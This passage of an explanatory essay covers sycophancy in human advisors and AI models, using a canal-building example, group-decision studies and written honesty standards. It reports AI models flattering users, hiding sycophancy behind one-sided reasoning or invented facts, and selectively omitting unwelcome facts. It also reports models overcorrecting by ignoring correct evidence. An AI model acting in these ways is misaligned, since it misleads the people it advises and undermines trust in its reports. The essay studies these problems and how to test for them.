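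People who faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate making the same arguments thought of more reasons to support their own position.

The second experiment, published in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. In one version, everyone knew the advocate really held the assigned opinion. Even then, only the unassigned dissenter led people to produce more solutions to a management problem, and more creative ones.

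One explanation is that a sincere objection is itself evidence. Someone assigned to oppose a canal will object whether or not the plan is sound, so the fact that they object has a likelihood ratio of 1 and tells us nothing about the plan. A colleague who objects unprompted is more likely to do so if something is wrong. The arguments can be informative in both cases, because whether the river is low doesn't depend on who mentions it.

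Nemeth's experiments measured thoughts and ideas rather than correct decisions. Reviews cited in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) found that devil's advocates did improve group decisions. An assigned critic may therefore be better than none, especially if the critic has to bring facts that the leader can check.

An AI model can write the case against a principal's plan in seconds, without the career risk a human adviser might face. But a fluent case shows little by itself, because the model can also write one against a good plan. Reading the model's reasoning doesn't settle whether its advice is honest either. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models sometimes hide sycophancy behind one-sided reasoning or even invented facts.

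### Comparing several advisors

Consulting several advisors helps if they leave out different things. Suppose each of three advisors has a 50 percent chance of failing to mention that the water is low in summer. If they decide independently, the leader has a 12.5 percent chance of never hearing about it. But if all three omit it whenever the leader seems enthusiastic, which is half the time, the chance is 50 percent.

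Advisors also make the same mistakes if they have read the same summary. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. In most groups, each person had only part of the information, and the group could tell who was best only by combining it.

| Members' opinions before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All favored the same wrong candidate | 7% |
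| Favored different wrong candidates | 26% |
| Disagreed, with one member favoring the best candidate | 62% |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong, apparently because it made people discuss the evidence more. When every member had all the information, every group chose correctly. The groups with partial information brought up 79 percent of the facts that all members knew, but only 55 percent of those that just one member knew.

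A leader should collect the advisors' facts instead of counting their votes. If nobody lies, every reported finding is true, so one advisor who mentions the river tells the leader more than two who only say they like the canal. Asking for separate written lists of facts before a meeting makes it harder for advisors to copy one another. Including people with opposing interests also helps, since a railway company, for example, has a reason to point out the canal's flaws.

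Answers from three AI models are less independent than they appear, because their developers use similar text and training methods. The models may all omit the same facts, especially if the user pastes the same enthusiastic request into each one.

### Checking advice against what happened

Outcomes provide a lot of evidence about advisors who make forecasts. Suppose one advisor gives a canal a 20 percent chance of success and another gives it 94 percent. If the canal fails, the evidence favors the first advisor by about 13 to 1, because the first gave failure an 80 percent chance and the second gave it 6 percent. But if 20 percent was the right estimate, one canal in five like this would succeed, and the evidence would then favor the overconfident advisor by 4.7 to 1.

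A fair judgment of whether advice was honest depends on what the advisor knew at the time. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) make the same point about AI models. They reason that good evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported claim can turn out to be true.

An advisor who only selects which findings to report makes no forecast, so outcomes reveal little about their honesty. It's more useful to compare the briefing with the advisor's file and see which findings were left out, which can be done without waiting ten years to see whether barges use the canal. If an advisor slants one briefing in five, a reviewer who checks ten at random against the files has an 89 percent chance of including at least one slanted briefing. An advisor who is frank about everything except the canal would probably escape a random check, so the reviewer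 should start with the plans the leader obviously loved.

### Correcting too far

A leader who tries too hard to avoid flattery can also lose information. An honest advisor reviewing 50 good plans and 50 bad ones might approve all the good ones and, by mistake, 5 of the bad ones. A leader who always follows this advice makes 95 correct decisions. One who follows the objections but tosses a coin whenever the advisor approves can expect about 72. As in the models of informed listeners, knowing that some advisors cater doesn't tell a leader how heavily to discount this one.

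Advisors can also overcorrect. If an advisor objects to every plan in order to look independent, the objections carry no information. In a reversal test, this contrarian would present facts against whatever the leader prefers, and an honest advisor might do the same to fill in what each leader has overlooked. But the contrarian's conclusion would also change with the leader's preference, while the honest advisor would give an enthusiast and a skeptic the same forecast.

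Bhalla and Gligorić found something similar in Claude Haiku 4.5. When a confident user suggested yes to a contested public question, the model was on average less than half as likely to answer yes as when the user suggested no.

A more common problem is that training AI models to resist pressure makes them ignore evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how often models abandoned correct answers when a user merely disagreed, and how often they corrected wrong ones when shown a relevant reference note. On a fact-checking task, training Llama 3.1 to resist pressure reduced unjustified changes by 32.9 percentage points but justified ones by 53.7. Training models both to resist pressure and to respond to evidence helped, but didn't remove the conflict on every task.

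In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models that had learned from examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4 to 46.7 percent of users' correct suggestions.

Shapira and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus looks much more independent by this measure, but it also adopted only 27 percent of suggestions from a source described as trustworthy, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet. Half of these suggestions corrected an answer the model had got wrong.

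It may be possible to reduce sycophancy without making models ignore evidence. Bhalla and Gligorić had models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought sycophancy close to zero in most models, and the researchers report that the models still responded to real evidence. It also made Claude Haiku more contrary.

A reversal test should be paired with a test of whether the advisor responds to evidence. After checking that the advisor's assessment stays the same when only the leader's preference changes, the leader can supply a real new fact, such as a survey showing that a reservoir could feed the locks all summer. An honest advisor should then become more optimistic about the canal, and one who doesn't is stubborn rather than independent.

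### Written standards

Some organizations forbid misleading people by selecting which facts to present. US intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its Claude models should behave, and OpenAI has a similar document for its models, the Model Spec.

| Standard | Operative words | Left to judgment |
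|---|---|---|
| Directive 203 | Analysts "must consider alternative perspectives and contrary information" | Which alternatives are plausible enough to include |
| Anthropic's constitution | No false impressions created through "technically true statements or selective framings" | Whether the false impression was intentional |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | No deliberate withholding of what would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth" | What counts as material, and as deliberate |

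A human selector who hid the six findings to mislead the leader would violate any of these standards. It's harder to apply the words "intentionally" and "deliberately" to an AI model that leaves out the river because training favored agreeable answers. Another rule in the Model Spec avoids this difficulty. On objective questions, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. This is close to a reversal test, and anyone can check whether a model follows it without knowing what the model intended. But it's debatable how far the rule covers judgments, such as whether a canal is worth building.

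The validator is harder to catch under rules about information, because the leader has all ten findings. Both companies also tell their models not to flatter or be sycophantic, but someone still has to decide when praise is deserved. Directive 203 bars analysts from shaping their assessments to advocate a policy, so an analyst who praised the canal to promote it would violate it. It also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. The avoider fears displeasing the leader rather than being wrong, but an assessment that omitted the canal's likely failure would still fall short of the directive.

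The standards differ most when someone asks for only one side. Directive 203 makes no explicit exception for a policymaker who wants only supporting evidence, so an analyst who lists that evidence shouldn't present the list as an assessment. Anthropic applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions and doesn't count arguing a side at the user's request as lying. OpenAI also lets users ask for a particular perspective.

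A model may therefore write a speech using only the four favorable findings. Neither company's rule fully settles what the model should do if the leader later asks it to turn the speech into a cabinet paper. The leader knows the speech was one-sided, but the other ministers may not. At a minimum, the model could title the paper "Arguments for the canal" and tell the leader six findings are missing.
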